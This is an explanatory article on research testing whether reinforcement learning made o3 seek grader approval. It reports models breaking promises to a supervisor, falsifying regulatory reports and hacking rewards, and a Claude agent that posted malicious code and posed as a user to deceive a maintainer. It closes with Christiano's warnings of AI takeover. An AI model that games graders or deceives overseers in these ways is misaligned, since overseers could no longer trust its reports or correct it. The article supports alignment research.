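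The experiment needed two parties with opposing preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference tended to infer that the others shared it. A model that wrote comprehensions might therefore have been trying to please either the grader or the user.

The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = log-odds of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − log-odds when the grader prefers loops

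A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers also tested two other coding style choices, the type of quotation mark and the way a program handles errors. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. To test every pair in both directions, the researchers trained 36 separate copies for each of four stages of o3's reinforcement learning.

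Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties, while the gaps between those three parties changed comparatively little. If later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents, all the gaps should have widened. However, the increase was clear in two of the four evaluations that the researchers examined most closely and mixed in the other two.

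Coding style is harmless, so the researchers then used documents in which one party wanted honesty and the other wanted the task completed by any means. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted completion |
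|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and 68 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. The model became much more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer could mistake this for a real improvement in honesty, but it might disappear as soon as the model expected a different grader.

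The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It usually identified the right party. But the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four evaluations, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader and the new training was weak. The measured preference for the grader also grew when models learned to hack their rewards. On the comprehension test, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one open model, but only from 2 to 15 points for another.

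### How general is the result?

None of this isolates the effect of human ratings. The o3 run focused on capabilities, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader. Human raters might be harder to anticipate than software tests, because they disagree with one another and leave fewer clues about what they will check. But in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to treat users differently according to how they were likely to rate it. It may have done so by responding to cues in their messages, without any wider aim of pleasing graders.

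Another weakness is that the implanted beliefs were false and often implausible (one document claimed that OpenAI's leadership had called double quotes a commitment), and in some evaluations the models seldom recalled them. The researchers matched the documents for length and variety but can't rule out some other difference between them that favoured the grader. They also tested versions of o3 from before safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave.

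The main reply so far is *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project that applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It did not find that the training had the effect seen in o3. One small project can't overturn the o3 result, and the two models were trained differently, but the finding counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind produces a measurable reward-seeker.

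Evidence from Anthropic's models points the other way, though it mostly concerns awareness of graders rather than seeking their approval. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations that found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

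Good behaviour can generalise as well. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader reinforcement learning run. The model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction. It also improved on dozens of evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception, and the improvement extended to tasks and grading methods that the training hadn't used. This is encouraging, but a model that seeks reward might also do well on these evaluations if it had learned that graders generally reward honesty. Giving the trained model documents in which the grader rewards dishonesty would test this more directly.

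### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". It also reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary fix, because it gives models an incentive to score highly and doesn't teach them to help people for its own sake. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants.

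Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as estimating the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10% than 1%.

In one of his examples, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to complete a challenge during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. It then created a second identity and posed as a user of the software to persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable. The agent deceived a person who stood in its way, but the incident doesn't show whether it wanted a grader's approval or had learned to complete tasks by any available means.

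The o3 experiments support one part of Christiano's argument, that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on how it expects to be graded. They don't show a model trying to seize control of the grading. Christiano's forecast also depends on how quickly AI improves and whether governments slow it down. By Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
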